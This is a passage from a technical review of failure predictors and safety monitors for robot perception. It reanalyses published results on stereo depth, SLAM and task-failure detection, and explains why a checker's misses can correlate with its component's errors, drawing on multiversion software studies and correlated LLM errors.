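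| Test scenes | Method | Recall | F1 | Errors caught | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | failure predictor | 0.870 | 0.687 | 80% | 27% |
| City | ensemble | 0.853 | 0.720 | 74% | 34% |
| City | dropout | 0.800 | 0.626 | 67% | 19% |
| Neighborhood | failure predictor | 0.816 | 0.652 | 74% | 25% |
| Neighborhood | ensemble | 0.827 | 0.720 | 72% | 36% |
| Neighborhood | dropout | 0.812 | 0.672 | 72% | 28% |

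The last two columns are not in the paper but can be calculated from its scores. The published recall seems to be the average of the share of wrong pixels that a method flags and the share of correct pixels that it leaves unflagged. A method that never flags a pixel gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, an average of 0.5, which is exactly what untuned dropout scored. Untuned dropout's other scores imply that about 2.5 percent of pixels were wrong in City and 4.7 percent in Neighborhood. The remaining figures follow from these rates and reproduce the published F1 scores.

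A recall of 0.870 therefore does not mean that the predictor caught 87 percent of the errors. In 100,000 pixels from City, about 2,500 would be wrong. The predictor would flag about 7,300 pixels, including 2,000 real errors. The ensemble would flag about 5,500, including nearly 1,900 real errors. The predictor thus catches about 130 more errors but raises about 1,600 more false alarms, or roughly 12 for each extra error. Those false alarms are worth accepting if missing an error is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example of a car deciding whether to stop. F1 weights missed errors and false alarms equally, so the ensemble scores higher on it.

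The predictor did better than the ensemble on another measure, negative log likelihood, where lower is better. The published scores were −0.872 for the predictor and −0.818 for the ensemble in City, and −0.806 and −0.770 in Neighborhood. F1 depends only on whether each pixel's failure probability passes a threshold, while likelihood depends on the probability itself. Suppose one method gives a wrong pixel a failure probability of 20 percent and another gives it 0.1 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, both methods miss the error, and this pixel affects their F1 scores equally. The log loss is 1.6 for the first method and 6.9 for the second, because the second was much more confident in a wrong answer. A correct pixel with a failure probability of 51 percent counts as a false alarm and one with 49 percent doesn't, but their log losses are almost equal.

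A method can therefore give better probabilities and still have a worse F1 score. Rabiee and Biswas attribute the predictor's better likelihood to its being trained to model the error distribution directly, while the ensemble only measures how much its networks vary. This is plausible, but the scores are hard to interpret. The log loss of a yes-or-no prediction cannot be negative, so the published values must be on another scale, which the paper does not explain. Comparing the methods at every threshold would also be useful, because raising the predictor's threshold might remove most of its extra false alarms.

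The predictor did worse in Neighborhood. Its F1 score fell from 0.687 to 0.652, below that of dropout, while the ensemble's stayed at 0.720. The predictor wrongly flagged 11 percent of correct pixels, up from 5 percent, and it now raised more than 35 false alarms for each extra error it caught compared with the ensemble. Averaging three predictors raised the share of errors caught from 74 to 79 percent but lowered F1 further, to 0.640.

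Bad labels probably did not cause this drop. The simulated car had a depth camera that gave the exact distance for every pixel, and the predictor's labels most likely came from it, though the paper does not say so explicitly. If so, the labels had a sensitivity of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, and the comparison shows how well a failure predictor can do with perfect labels rather than consistency labels. A predictor trained on labels from a Kinect or from later estimates would probably do worse.

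Rabiee and Biswas could also have hurt the predictor by training it on the same images as the stereo network. Networks usually make fewer errors on images they have trained on, so the predictor may have learned from fewer and less varied failures than the test contained. The ensemble was tuned on the same images, so this problem affected both methods to some extent.

The predictor's clearest advantage was speed. It needed 17 milliseconds and 17 MB of memory per image, compared with 245 milliseconds and 222 MB for the ensemble or dropout. But the ensemble's time includes estimating depth, which the robot has to do anyway. If three passes take 245 milliseconds, one takes about 82, so estimating depth once and running the predictor would take about 99 milliseconds. At that speed, the robot could process about ten images a second instead of the ensemble's four, which is about 2.5 times as fast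 rather than 15 times.

### Simple confidence scores are hard to beat

Research on image classifiers gives another reason for caution. A classifier usually ends with a softmax function, which turns its output into a probability for each class. The simplest confidence score is the highest of these probabilities. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared this score with more elaborate methods on six groups of datasets. It also tested how well each method worked when the data changed, for example with blurred images, unfamiliar varieties of a known class and entirely new classes.

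One of these methods, ConfidNet, is close to a failure predictor. It adds a second network to the classifier and trains it to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Unlike the predictors for robots, it takes the classifier's internal features as input and learns from human labels. The table shows the error rate among the images that a system would accept, averaged over all confidence thresholds, so lower is better. The last column gives results for the softmax score averaged over 50 dropout runs.

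| Test images | Softmax | ConfidNet | Softmax with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife photographs, familiar conditions | 6.2% | 14.3% | 5.3% |
| wildlife photographs, changed conditions | 7.0% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| small photographs, corrupted | 28.9% | 29.0% | 26.9% |
| medical images, familiar conditions | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| medical images, changed conditions | 14.3% | 13.2% | 15.1% |

ConfidNet did best on the medical images but did much worse than plain softmax on the wildlife photographs. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beat the softmax score across a realistic range of failures. Out-of-distribution detectors did best only on images of new classes, mainly those unrelated to the training data, and were worse at detecting errors on familiar classes under changed conditions.

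*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found that no advanced score consistently outperformed softmax across its datasets, and *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) still describes softmax as the best score across many datasets and network designs.

Rounding in a careless test can make softmax confidence look worse at predicting failures than it is, and a learned predictor might appear to beat it for that reason alone. The AUROC, a common ranking score, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Jaeger and colleagues found that for one accurate network, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many of the highest probabilities to exactly 1, which left those images tied and lowered the AUROC from 95 to 86 percent.

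More recent work has improved on softmax by adding to it instead of replacing it. A classifier describes each image with hundreds of internal features, but the softmax score is a single number that many changes in those features hardly affect. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) takes the part of the features that has little effect on the score, measures how far it is from that of correctly classified training images of the same predicted class, and combines this distance with the softmax score. The combination matched or improved on softmax alone in 382 of 385 tests with changed data, and the gains were largest for natural changes rather than artificial corruption.

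The gains were often small. For two versions of the same network, Shin and Kim report AUROC gains of 0.42 percentage points for the one with the weaker softmax score and 0.08 for the other. Across many networks, they found that a second signal helped more when the component's own confidence was less reliable. In the forest results, too, the predictor helped most where the depth system's own uncertainty was almost useless. Daftry and colleagues expected that combining their predictor with that uncertainty would work better than the predictor alone.

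Despite these benchmark results, a failure predictor can still help a robot when a component gives no confidence score. If an object detector misses a car, for example, a predictor that reads the raw image can still flag the place. But if a component does give a confidence score, a test must compare the predictor with that score to show that the predictor is worth adding. The 2019 results of Rabiee and Biswas include no such comparison, although their first stereo method gave only a yes-or-no answer for each point on the floor. The benchmarks also tested each method on many kinds of data, while each robot study used one or two environments.

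### Predicting driving and localisation failures

Hecker and colleagues tested a predictor for a complete driving model in 2018. They counted a large difference between the model's steering angle or speed and the human driver's as a failure. They divided about 150,000 short sequences from Swiss roads into three equal parts, then trained the driving model on the first, trained the failure predictor on the second and tested both on the third. The predictor needed separate training data because a model's errors on its own training data are too small to represent its real failures. Rabiee and Biswas's comparison of stereo networks did not have this safeguard.

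The predictor estimated whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds, so that a person could take over. The test then handed a fixed share of the driving to a human, starting with the sequences the predictor rated most dangerous. The table shows how much safer this was than handing over control at regular intervals for the same share of the time.

| Share driven by the human | Failure: over 5° or 2 km/h | Failure: over 7° or 3 km/h | Failure: over 10° or 5 km/h |
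|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7% | +23% | +53% |
| 25% | +19% | +65% | +154% |
| 40% | +35% | +116% | +350% |

The figures make sense if they compare the number of failures that remain. Handing over a quarter of the driving at regular intervals should leave about 75 percent of the failures. An improvement of 154 percent would reduce this to 75/2.54, or about 30 percent. With the strictest definition of failure, about 63 percent would remain. The predictor also did better than sorting the sequences by the driving model's dropout uncertainty.

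Hecker and colleagues suggest that the strict definition gives worse results because people's steering and speed vary slightly for no important reason. A strict limit raises the label false-alarm rate, since many labels then mark ordinary variation between drivers, which nobody could predict from the images.

Even with the loosest limits, a failure in this test is not always dangerous. The driving model did not know where the driver wanted to go, and many of its failures occurred at intersections. If the driver turned left and the model would safely have gone straight, the label is "failure". The test used the same definition of failure as the training, so the predictor also got credit for learning that drivers turn at intersections. If the driver and the model both missed the same hazard, the label would be "safe" in both the training and the test data.

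Rabiee and Biswas describe a model by Gurău and colleagues (2018) that uses the robot's location and sensor data to predict failures from earlier ones in the same environment. Location can help when an image shows no sign of trouble. For example, a robot that once failed at a particular glass door can act cautiously there even when the glass is clean. The approach needs enough recorded failures from that environment, so it offers little help in a new building. It also needs a way to detect the first failure at the door.

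*SHARE* (2026), which concerns augmented-reality headsets in workplaces shared with robots, trains a network to predict the error in a mapping system's estimated position. It runs the mapping system on recordings with known camera poses and labels each frame with the difference between the estimated and true positions. The labels include errors that a comparison of two estimates would miss if both shared them, but they are available only for recordings with known poses. The network also takes information about the mapping system's internal state as input, so it cannot make a prediction before the mapping system runs, whereas a predictor that needs only the image can.

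### From perception errors to failed tasks

Several newer systems predict or detect whether a robot's whole task is failing, instead of checking one perception module. *FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to judge a robot arm's planned movements and correct those likely to fail. It trains this model on examples generated automatically from existing robot recordings. Qi and colleagues combine many simple labels of success or failure with fewer written explanations, and report detection rates up to 30 percent better than those of earlier methods.

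*RoboMonitor* (2026) also reduces the need for labels, by first training a network on 25 hours of unlabelled recordings from 12 manipulation tasks. The recordings include camera images, the robot's state and its commands. It then trains the network on labelled examples from four tasks to recognise each task's current phase, its completion and any failure. Two of these tasks did not appear in the unlabelled recordings.

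These systems do not directly test whether a checker can predict perception errors, because a task can fail even when perception is perfect, for instance if a part slips from the gripper. But task outcomes could reveal errors that a comparison between sensors misses. If a robot's stereo system and depth camera both fail to detect a glass door, their outputs agree, but a collision with the door would reveal the error.

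## Trials of robots and mapping systems that act on the predictions

A failure predictor helps a robot only if the robot can take a better action when warned. A trial of the whole system therefore tests the response as well as the predictor. It can also measure success without relying on the robot's sensors, for example by counting how often a pilot has to step in to prevent a crash.

### Evasive moves on a forest drone

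Daftry and colleagues flew their drone through dense forest at 1.5 metres per second, on a light tether that US regulations required. The drone sent its camera images to a computer on the ground, which estimated depth, chose a path and sent it back. When the failure score rose above 0.5, the drone made the sideways or vertical moves described earlier for 3 seconds, and normal planning resumed once the score had improved.

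These moves suit the drone's depth system, which compares images taken from different positions. Moving sideways gives it a new position, unlike turning on the spot. Trying several directions can also get the camera out of glare. The team designed the moves by hand for a few known failures, so they may not help with others, such as those caused by mirrors, where moving sideways would only confirm the wrong depth.

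With the predictor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average, or about 11 minutes, before the pilot had to prevent a crash. This was significantly better than the baseline, an earlier system by Ross and colleagues (2013) that also steered with a single camera. The team tested in two areas, with about one tree per 36 square metres in the first and one per 144 in the second. The paper calls the denser area low-density, apparently by mistake. The predictor's advantage was larger there, where the drone has less room to recover from a wrong depth estimate.

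The average comes from several runs, but at one intervention per kilometre even long flights produce few interventions. For example, five interventions in 5 km would be compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 430 metres to 3 km between interventions. The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the predictions and how much from the moves themselves. Random sideways moves would sometimes improve the drone's depth estimates too, so a useful control would be to trigger the same number of moves at random.

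Daftry and colleagues looked at the images that triggered alerts during one flight. Some were overexposed, some were taken during fast rotations, and some showed open ground, which the predictor had not seen in training. The open-ground alerts may have been false alarms, since open ground is probably easy to fly over. The team could not check this because they had no ground truth during these flights.

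The pilot's interventions provide evidence about errors that the predictor's labels could not reveal. If the stereo rig and the single camera had both missed thin branches, the predictor would have learned to rate those images as safe, but the pilot would still have had to intervene. Such interventions affect the average distance, but the average doesn't show how many there were.

### Giving unreliable features less influence

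*IV-SLAM* uses its predictions inside the mapping system, so the robot does not have to change its route. It modifies two steps of ORB-SLAM, a widely used visual mapping system. ORB-SLAM is a strong baseline because it already rejects bad matches in several ways.

The first change limits how many features the system takes from each part of an image. The system divides the image into equal cells and gives each cell a limit inversely proportional to its total predicted cost. If the costs add up to 10 in one cell and 40 in another, the first cell's limit is four times as high.

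The second change affects the penalty for reprojection errors that bundle adjustment minimises. Let x be a feature's squared error, scaled by its expected error. The penalty is the Huber loss:

L(x) = x,  if x < δ

L(x) = 2√(δx) − δ,  otherwise

Below the limit δ, the penalty grows with the square of the error. Above it, the penalty grows only in proportion to the error, which stops a few bad matches from dominating the result. (The paper prints the second line as 2δ(√x − δ/2), but the loss would then jump at x = δ, so the form above is probably what was intended.) ORB-SLAM's usual approach treats all features of the same size alike, while *IV-SLAM* sets a separate limit for each feature from its predicted cost ĉ, which lies between 0 and 1:

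δ = 7.82 × (1 − ĉ) / (1 + ĉ)

If errors follow the expected bell curve, a correct stereo match exceeds the maximum limit of 7.82 only 5 percent of the time.

Suppose a match is 5 pixels off and the expected error is 1 pixel, so x = 25. Raising ĉ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the limit from 7.82 to 0.41 and the penalty from about 20 to about 6, and it reduces the match's influence on the estimated camera position by more than three quarters. A match in the same region that is only half a pixel off still counts in full, so a false warning does little harm at this step if the match is good. It can do more harm at the first step, because a feature that the software never extracts cannot contribute at all.

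The table compares the two systems. Translation error is the error in the estimated movement as a share of the distance travelled. EuRoC is a public set of recordings from a small drone. The campus recordings come from a wheeled robot that covered more than 7 km indoors and outdoors over a week, and they include reflections, glare and moving shadows.

| Recordings | Translation error, ORB-SLAM | Translation error, IV-SLAM | Mean distance between tracking failures, ORB-SLAM | Mean distance between tracking failures, IV-SLAM |
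|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.77% | 0.77% | no failures | no failures |
| EuRoC | 5.64% | 4.74% | one failure | one failure |
| Campus | 9.20% | 5.85% | 357 m | 621 m |
| Simulated city | 18.20% | 12.25% | 313 m | 450 m |

On KITTI, ORB-SLAM had few problems for the predictor to solve. On EuRoC, a single difficult sequence accounts for about 70 percent of the improvement, and ORB-SLAM alone did slightly better on several easy ones. The large gains came from recordings that the team made to include difficult conditions, so they don't show how much a robot would benefit in ordinary use.

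The number of campus failures must also be small. If the whole 7 km had been used for testing, 357 metres between failures would mean about 20 failures, and 621 metres would mean about 11. The test set covered only part of that distance, so the difference was probably fewer than nine failures.

However, the translation errors may understate the benefit, because Rabiee and Biswas calculated them only for stretches where a system was still tracking its position. After a failure, the software restarted the system further along the route. ORB-SLAM failed more often, so its average leaves out more of the hardest stretches.

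*IV-SLAM* lost track more often than ORB-SLAM on two simulated routes with fast turns, in which few features stay in view from one image to the next. *IV-SLAM* rejected features on the rough asphalt near the car and could not find enough others to replace them. ORB-SLAM kept the asphalt features and continued tracking, but with large errors. This is not necessarily better for a robot, which can stop if it detects that it has lost track but may drive on if its estimated position is badly wrong.

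All of these results come from replayed recordings, so neither system's output steered the robot. The comparison is fair because both systems processed the same images. But a replay cannot show whether a robot relying on the estimated position would have reached its destination, or whether it could have avoided the problem by turning more slowly.

The campus results do support one claim about generalisation, that the predictor learns from frequent small errors to prevent rare large ones, provided that both have the same visible cause. Because of the lidar filter, it learns mostly from frames with only a few bad features. Rabiee and Biswas give the example of the robot's moving shadow. Features on the shadow often have large errors during training, but the rest of the scene keeps the position estimate correct. The predictor can then reduce the influence of shadow features when the shadow fills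 most of the image, which is when ORB-SLAM fails.

Later systems build similar predictions into the mapping software. *MAC-VO* (2024) uses learned uncertainty to filter out unreliable features in stereo visual odometry. *Statistical Uncertainty Learning for Robust Visual-Inertial State Estimation* (2025) learns each measurement's uncertainty from the results of bundle adjustment and uses it to weight later measurements. This lets the system adapt as it runs, but it could also reinforce a mistake. If bundle adjustment has treated a passing bus as stationary, the features on the bus will look reliable and gain weight.

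### Planning routes around likely failures

A robot can also use predictions to choose where to go, but it has to distinguish the perception errors that matter from those that don't. If the stereo system misjudges the distance to a ceiling lamp, nothing happens, but the same error on a box in the corridor can cause a collision. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* therefore treats whether an error will occur and whether it would matter as separate questions.

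The first model predicts failures in stereo depth and is trained on labels from a depth camera. It selects image patches where the predicted probability of an error is above 0.5. A second model learns which of these patches lead to a failed task. A human operator signals whenever the robot fails, and the software labels the patches from a fixed period before each signal with the type of failure. Catastrophic failures, such as collisions, end the task, but the robot can continue with help after other failures, such as getting stuck behind a phantom obstacle.

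The second model consists of two neural networks. One takes all the selected patches in their original positions, with the rest of the image blank, and the other takes each patch separately. The system predicts a failure only if both networks detect evidence of one. Blanking out the rest of the image makes it harder for the model to memorise the training building. Memorisation is a risk because robots fail at tasks much less often than they misjudge depth, so the model has few failures to learn from. A single network trained on whole images did about equally well in the training environment but clearly worse in a new one.

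The planner uses a map of places connected by routes, and each route has a travel time and a probability of failure. If a corridor takes 60 seconds but has a 10 percent chance of a failure that adds 300 seconds, its expected travel time is about 90 seconds, so the planner chooses a safe detour of 80 seconds.

Each time the robot drives along a route, the software updates the route's failure probability using log odds. If p is the latest prediction and l₀ is the starting value, then

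new l = log(p / (1 − p)) + old l − l₀

For example, suppose the starting probability is 1 percent and the model predicts 30 percent on each of two passes. The estimate rises to 30 percent after the first pass and 95 percent after the second. The rule treats the passes as independent evidence, although both may show the same puddle from nearly the same position, so a repeated false alarm could close a usable corridor.

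The trial compared this planner with one that needs no failure predictor and instead avoids places where the robot has failed before. The robot has to fail in a place before that second planner can learn to avoid it. The table shows the results in environments that were new to the robot.

| Trial | Tasks | Completed, with failure predictor | Completed, with failure history only | Catastrophic failures avoided, with predictor | Catastrophic failures avoided, with history only |
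|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Real robot, whole floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

These are the most direct results here on whether failure predictions help a robot that drives itself. In the large real-world test, the robot drove more than 1.5 km around one floor of a building. The extra caution added little time. In simulation, the planner with the predictor took no longer on average than a planner that was given the true failure probabilities in advance, counting only tasks that both completed.

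Testing in new environments favours the predictor, because a planner that learns from its own failures has no data about those environments at first. After months in one building, that planner would have recorded most of the places where failures occur, and the predictor's advantage would shrink. The hazards were mainly textureless obstacles and reflective surfaces, which cause frequent and visible stereo errors. When the second model's predictions were wrong, the cause of the failure usually looked very different from the training examples.

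The two-stage design also prevents the second model from learning to recognize hazards that the first model misses. Suppose the robot hits a glass door that the depth camera never detected. The operator signals a failure, so the robot has a correct label for the event. But the first model rated the glass as safe and left it out of the selected patches. The second model therefore trains on an image in which the door is blank, and cannot learn what glass looks like. The planner does raise the failure probability of that route, so the robot can avoid the same door next time, but not a similar door elsewhere.

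### Learning from failed tasks

One way to avoid this problem is to train the checker on the outcomes of whole tasks, without first selecting patches, as researchers now do for robot arms controlled by large neural networks. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) recorded attempts at tasks such as folding cloth and labelled each one only as a success or a failure. They gave every frame of a successful attempt a risk of 0, and gave the frames of a failed attempt a risk that rises steadily from 0 in the first to 1 in the last. The rising values are a rough guess, because a robot may do everything right until it drops a plate at the end.

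*ReAP* has two parts. One estimates the current risk from the camera images. The other predicts how the robot's next movement will change the scene and estimates the risk after that movement. An alarm sounds if either estimate passes its threshold.

Outcome labels can reveal some of the errors that all the sensors share. Here, the label sensitivity s is the probability that a perception error makes the task fail. For a glass door directly in the robot's path, s may be close to 1, compared with 0.05 in the depth camera example. For a glass wall beside the path, s may be close to 0, because the robot can misjudge the wall and still arrive. Outcome labels are therefore most sensitive to the errors that matter for the task, but they miss errors that happened to cause no harm. Failures unrelated to perception also raise the false-alarm rate f.

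The main drawback is that the robot has to fail during training. Liu and colleagues trained on 200 cloth-folding attempts, and the robot's success rate was 60 percent. If the rate was the same in the training data, about 80 of those attempts failed. That is acceptable for folding cloth, but not for a delivery robot that might drive into glass doors. Each attempt also provides only one label, while the Kinect supplied about 50 per frame.

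On the real robot, *ReAP* reached balanced accuracies of 71 percent for folding cloth, 90 percent for stacking plates and 80 percent for picking up cubes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without a false alarm, so guessing would score 50 percent. In one simulated test, *ReAP* detected 62 of 75 failures and raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful attempts. It transferred poorly to tasks left out of training, with a balanced accuracy of 68 percent.

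The alarms in the real-robot test did not affect the robot's movements, so Liu and colleagues could compare several monitors on the same attempts. However, the test does not show whether acting on an alarm would have helped. In *RoboMonitor*, alarms triggered prepared recovery routines. In 40 real trials of a packing task, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. The robot completed 35 trials, and no false alarm triggered a recovery.

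Some systems get labels more easily. *InFeR* (2025) describes navigation systems that learn from simple rules applied to recorded drives or from moments when a person took control. A person can take over before a crash, so the robot gets an example of a dangerous situation without the damage. Yang and colleagues generate their examples from existing recordings by comparing the gripper's positions around each grasp, although recordings of successful grasps contain no examples of unexpected failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses no failure data and instead checks for inconsistent movements and a lack of progress. Such a monitor may detect that a robot is pushing against a door, but probably only after contact.

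*RESCUE* (2026) examines whether acting on an alarm lowers the expected cost of completing a task. This depends on how often the robot fails, the cost of each response and whether there is still time to recover. For example, suppose acting on alarms rescues 80 percent of the attempts that would otherwise fail, each rescue saves 10 minutes, and each needless reset wastes 2 minutes. If 10 percent of attempts would fail, acting on alarms saves time overall as long as fewer than 44 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded trigger a false alarm. If only 1 percent would fail, the limit drops to 4 percent. When failures are rare, the checker must therefore raise far fewer false alarms, unless each failure is very serious.

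### Rare failures in short trials

Rare failures are also the hardest to study in a trial. The robot with the competence-aware planner completed all 31 of its real-world tasks, but even if those tasks were a random sample of its future work, its true failure rate could be as high as 9 percent. If the robot met an undetectable glass door in one out of 50 tasks, there would be a 53 percent chance that none of the 31 tasks included one.

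In a longer trial, the overall failure rate could hide a type of failure that the predictor never prevents. Suppose a robot without a predictor fails in 100 of 1,000 tasks, 95 times because of puddles and 5 times because of glass. A predictor that prevents 80 percent of the puddle failures and none of the glass failures leaves 19 puddle failures and 5 glass failures. The total would fall by 76 percent, although the robot would fail because of glass as often as before.

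## Does the checker fail where the component fails?

If a checker gives no warning when the component fails, the robot is no safer. Rabiee and Biswas raise this concern about neural-network components, because the failure predictor is then a second neural network with the same images as input. They answer that the two networks have different tasks. If an image is too dark for reliable depth estimation, the component still has to estimate depth, while the predictor only has to recognise that the image contains too little information, which is easier.

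This argument is convincing for darkness. If every pixel in a patch has a brightness of 0, 1 or 2 on a scale up to 255, a depth network has almost no pattern to work with, but a few lines of code can detect the problem. The argument also works for some images that contain plenty of information. In simulation, the predictor for the stereo network GA-Net correctly flagged foliage, traffic lights and the edges of cars. It could learn that GA-Net often gets the depth of leaves wrong without having to estimate that depth itself.

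Failures on unfamiliar objects are harder for a checker to predict. Suppose an overturned lorry lies across a road in bright sunlight, and a detector trained on upright vehicles confidently reports an empty road. The image shows the lorry clearly, but if the checker's training recordings contain no overturned lorries either, the checker has no examples of this failure to learn from. Checking is also more like the original task here than in depth estimation, because recognising that a detector has missed a lorry largely means detecting the lorry.

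Even if predicting failures is easier than perception itself, that doesn't help when the training labels are wrong. If the reference also fails to detect glass, no inconsistency is detected and the failure is labeled a success, so a more capable predictor only learns the wrong label more precisely.

Han and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, tested failure prediction without this labelling problem. They trained a second network to predict, from the image alone, whether an image classifier would name the object correctly. People had labelled the images, so the training data didn't depend on a consistency check that could miss errors. The predictor learned best from adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny changes calculated to make the classifier fail. After training on these, it could also predict errors on ordinary and mildly distorted photographs.

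These results support the claim that a network can learn another network's weaknesses, but they provide less evidence on whether the checker's task is easier. Each predictor started from a network already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and was then trained partly to reproduce the classifier's output. It therefore had roughly the same abilities as the component, unlike the small predictor that Rabiee and Biswas built for GA-Net. The distorted photographs also showed familiar objects with slight noise, blur, spatter or altered colours, so they don't test a case like the overturned lorry.

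### Why the two error rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose a component fails on 1 percent of inputs and its checker misses 10 percent of failures. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct share of unflagged failures, 0.1 percent of inputs, only if the checker's misses are unrelated to how hard the input is for the component.

Software engineers worked out the theory in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by running several independently written versions of a program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined all the programs that programmers might write for one specification. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

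E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var is the variance, a measure of how much θ differs between inputs. The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Even perfectly separate teams therefore produce programs that tend to fail together.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods, for which different inputs may be difficult. The same formula works for a component and its checker. Let e(x) again be the probability that the component is wrong on input x, and let m(x) be the probability that the checker would give no warning of an error there. If chance decides separately, for each kind of input, whether the component fails and whether the checker stays silent, then

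P(unflagged failure) = E[e·m] = E[e]·E[m] + Cov(e, m)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the checker tends to be weak on the inputs where the component is weak, and negative if it tends to be strong on them.

In the example, suppose 5 percent of scenes are hard. In those scenes the component fails 15 percent of the time and the checker misses 60 percent of failures. To keep the overall averages at 1 and 10 percent, the rates in easy scenes must be about 0.26 and 7.4 percent. For 100,000 scenes this gives:

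| Scenes | Number | Component failures | Failures without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5,000 | 750 | 450 |
| Easy | 95,000 | 250 | 18 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 468 |

Multiplying the component's average failure rate by the checker's average miss rate gives an estimate of 100 unflagged failures, or 0.10 percent of scenes, but the actual figure is about 0.47 percent. The checker misses 47 percent of actual failures because three quarters of them happen in hard scenes, where it is more likely to miss them.

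A team could get the misleading 10 percent by inserting artificial errors evenly across its recordings and counting how many the checker flags. Testing on the component's real errors gives 47 percent directly, but only if the team can find those errors without using the consistency check.

The covariance can also be negative, and this is more likely with a failure predictor than with a second program. Two programs for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs, whereas a failure predictor is trained to warn most where the component is weakest. If the checker in the example missed only 2 percent of failures in hard scenes, but still 10 percent on average, 41 failures per 100,000 scenes would go unflagged, less than half the number expected under independence.

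The different-task defence is a claim that the covariance is negative. This is plausible for puddles, where the labels train the predictor to flag failures. For glass, the covariance is probably positive, because the component often fails there and the labels train the predictor not to flag those failures.

### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) directly tested the independence assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th, thoroughly tested program.

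Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1 percent of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the cosine of a small angle is so close to 1 that limited precision can make different angles look equal. The four programmers all overlooked this problem without copying from each other.

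Knight and Leveson also criticised a proposed way of testing software that closely resembles consistency labelling, in which engineers would run two versions of a program on many inputs and treat the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. Two earlier experiments had used this method, so they could not have found errors that both versions shared. Knight and Leveson's own comparison relied on the 28th program. If that program shared a fault with the others, the comparison would have missed some joint failures, and the true number would be higher than the one they reported.

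Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that when three of the programs voted, the group was still about ten times as reliable on average as a single program. Some groups of three, however, were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The review also describes calculations of the covariance for real programs, which was positive for Knight and Leveson's data and negative only for an experiment in which researchers had deliberately planted the errors.

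### Networks that make the same mistakes

Measurements on language models suggest that neural networks share errors much as programs do, even though training starts from random numbers and different developers use different designs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

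This measure suits consistency checks well. If two depth networks are both wrong but give different distances, the check still detects a disagreement. When both are wrong, it labels the result "reliable" only if their answers match.

More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they had different developers and designs. This may be because better models no longer make simple mistakes, so most of their remaining errors are on questions with a plausible wrong answer. If the same is true of depth networks, a more accurate reference network would make fewer errors, but those errors would be harder to detect by comparison.

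Kim and colleagues then used one model to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. If a large depth model is used to label a smaller one's failures, it could overrate the smaller model in the same way.

Newer language models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

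*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since everyone who gave an event a low probability errs in the same direction if it happens.

Giving models slightly different inputs may not do much to reduce the errors they share. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained eight models to predict house prices, each with a different input variable left out, and found that models with similar inputs make similar errors.

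None of these experiments used robot perception. The closest evidence from depth estimation is Kim and Huang's finding that two networks of different designs agreed with each other more than either agreed with lidar. All the comparisons are also between models that do the same task, so they are a strong reason to distrust labels from a second network, but weaker evidence about the failure predictor, which does a different task from the component.

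### When the component improves

Even a checker that shares nothing with the component can become less useful as the component changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. A neural network drove the car, and a separate, fixed program used lidar to detect obstacles and braked in an emergency. The researchers saved the driving network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed each drive with the emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before a crash, so the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them.

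| Traffic | Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
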